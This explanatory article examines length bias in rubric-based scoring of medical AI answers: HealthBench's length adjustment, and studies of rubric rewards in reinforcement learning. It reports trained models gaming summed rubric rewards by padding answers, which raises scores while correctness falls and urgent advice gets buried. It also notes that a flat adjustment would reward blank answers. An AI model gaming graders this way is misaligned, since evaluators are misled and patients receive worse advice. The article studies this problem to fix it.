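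A rubric can discourage padding only if it has criteria against it. HealthBench has some. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) lists response length and level of detail among the qualities the benchmark covers. But such criteria carry much less weight than the ones that reward inclusion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to sort criteria by what they check. On HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 22.5% to criteria about errors or things to leave out. In RubricHub, a large set of machine-written training rubrics, the figures were 90.2% and 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs, but not all the ways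 it could be bloated or subtly wrong.

### Adjusting HealthBench for length

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on the company's own HealthBench benchmarks adjusted for answer length. It says that longer answers may contain more useful information, but also have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers could use length to inflate their scores. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them in proportion to the difference. On a 100-point scale, the adjustment per 500 characters is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard (a set of difficult conversations), and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional (a newer test of clinicians' requests).

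The table gives average length, raw score and adjusted score for four of the eight OpenAI models in the card.

| Model | HealthBench: characters | Raw | Adjusted | Professional: characters | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
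| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score of the eight models and the lowest adjusted score. On raw scores alone, OpenAI's models would seem to have become worse at health questions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6.

Across all eight models, the rank correlation between length and raw score is 0.95 on HealthBench but −0.48 on HealthBench Professional, where the model with the shortest answers did best. Eight models from one company are a small sample, but the contrast shows that a rubric score doesn't have to favour the model with the longest answers. OpenAI believes its strongest models score close to the highest level HealthBench can reliably measure. If their answers on HealthBench differ little in quality, length may account for most of the remaining differences in score.

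The adjustment can also reorder models from different developers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) gives its medical model a raw score of 41.9 on HealthBench Hard, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.6 and Claude Opus 5 at 38.3. After adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 41.2, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 32.0 and KMed-31B at 25.3. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Training raised KMed-31B's raw score by 18.9 points over its starting model, but its adjusted score by only 6.8.

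The other 12 points were not necessarily padding. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which borrowed the method for its own test, says the adjustment for HealthBench Professional is based on how scores changed with length at different levels of verbosity. That is better evidence than a comparison of different models, but the adjusted score, like AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, can still remove credit for content that a patient would have wanted.

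A flat rate also rewards blank answers. The formula in the KMed report implies that a blank answer meeting no criteria would gain 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, not far below the 18.5 that KMed-31B's starting model earned with real answers. No developer is known to have tried this. The clinical reasoning benchmark partly guards against such gains by keeping any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

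Developers tune their systems to the adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026) is a diagnostic system made up of several language model agents. On HealthBench Professional, its answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest, at 0.47, because they left out required items. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or warning signs. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At OpenAI's penalty rate, that reduction alone raises the adjusted score by 4.7 points if the raw score stays the same.

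### Rubric scores as training rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric scores to train Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions. Three leading language models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

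The trained model's answers also became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The model met 42.5% of the criteria that reward inclusion, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the others. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer, but meeting more of the other criteria was not linked to length. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't change the balance of the rubrics to see whether length would change too.

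Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same starting model and medical data but changed the reward by adding a measure of precision. Their method, FORK, defines precision as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage. A grader splits the answer into sentences and marks each one as necessary or not and correct or not. To decide which sentences are necessary, it gives each rubric criterion one unit of credit, shared equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences all recommend fluids, each gets a quarter of the credit, so repetition earns little.

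The table compares the results on held-out medical questions. GPT-5.4 judged the win rates without seeing a rubric.

| Training reward | Average characters | Rubric recall | Precision | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2,432 | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Rubric coverage | 9,195 | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 8,457 | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
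| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| FORK | 3,533 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Rewarding coverage made answers almost four times as long, and the judge almost never preferred them. FORK kept most of the gain in recall with answers less than half as long. The general criteria in the third row required every part to be necessary and every claim to be correct, yet they shortened answers by only 8%. Two items in a long checklist probably carry too little weight, and a policy can make up for missing them by meeting others. A harmonic mean makes low precision much harder to offset.

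Ryu and colleagues trained with GRPO, which divides by answer length and can therefore make wrong answers longer. But they used it for every reward in the table, so it can't explain why one policy wrote 9,195 characters and another 3,533. The win rates are harder to interpret because the judge also rated conciseness, where FORK gained most over the coverage rewards, although it gained on correctness and relevance too.

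The size of the effect varies by subject. On science questions, the coverage reward lengthened answers from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, and the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons. Training can also shorten answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) tracked answer length under three rewards. Length grew out of control with a rubric reward and no length penalty, stayed stable with the penalty, and shrank to almost nothing when the reward depended only on the outcome.

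### Whether length itself does the damage

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria is the real fault and long answers are only a symptom. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but a separate score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a wordy answer.

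When a reward adds up scores for separate criteria, a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting easy points elsewhere. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness. Grouping the criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss.

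This is good evidence that shortening answers isn't enough to fix the problem, but length may still be part of it. An answer that is four times as long as the original and is then cut by 42% is still 2.3 times as long. The best version of the grouped reward also cancels a group's points for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it answered the message about the baby in 5,300 characters and met both criteria, but its average appropriateness was 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

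The KMed Team found that how criteria are combined directly affects length. They trained the same model with two rewards based on the same rubrics. One reward was the sum of the points from a judge that checked each criterion, and the other was a single overall score that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric.

| Reward | Positive criteria met | HealthBench Hard, raw | HealthBench Hard, adjusted |
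|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of criteria | 89.6% | 56.2 | 3.8 |
| Single overall score | 72.9% | 50.5 | 31.9 |

The summed reward produced answers about twice as long as the single overall score did. The averages were roughly 8,700 and 4,400 characters, estimated from the gaps between raw and adjusted scores. The team suggests that a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once further items no longer change its impression, whereas a sum rises with every item the answer satisfies. They chose the single score for KMed-31B. Its answers on HealthBench Hard are still about 60% longer than those of the model it started from, though some of that growth may come from an earlier training stage in which it imitated another model's answers.
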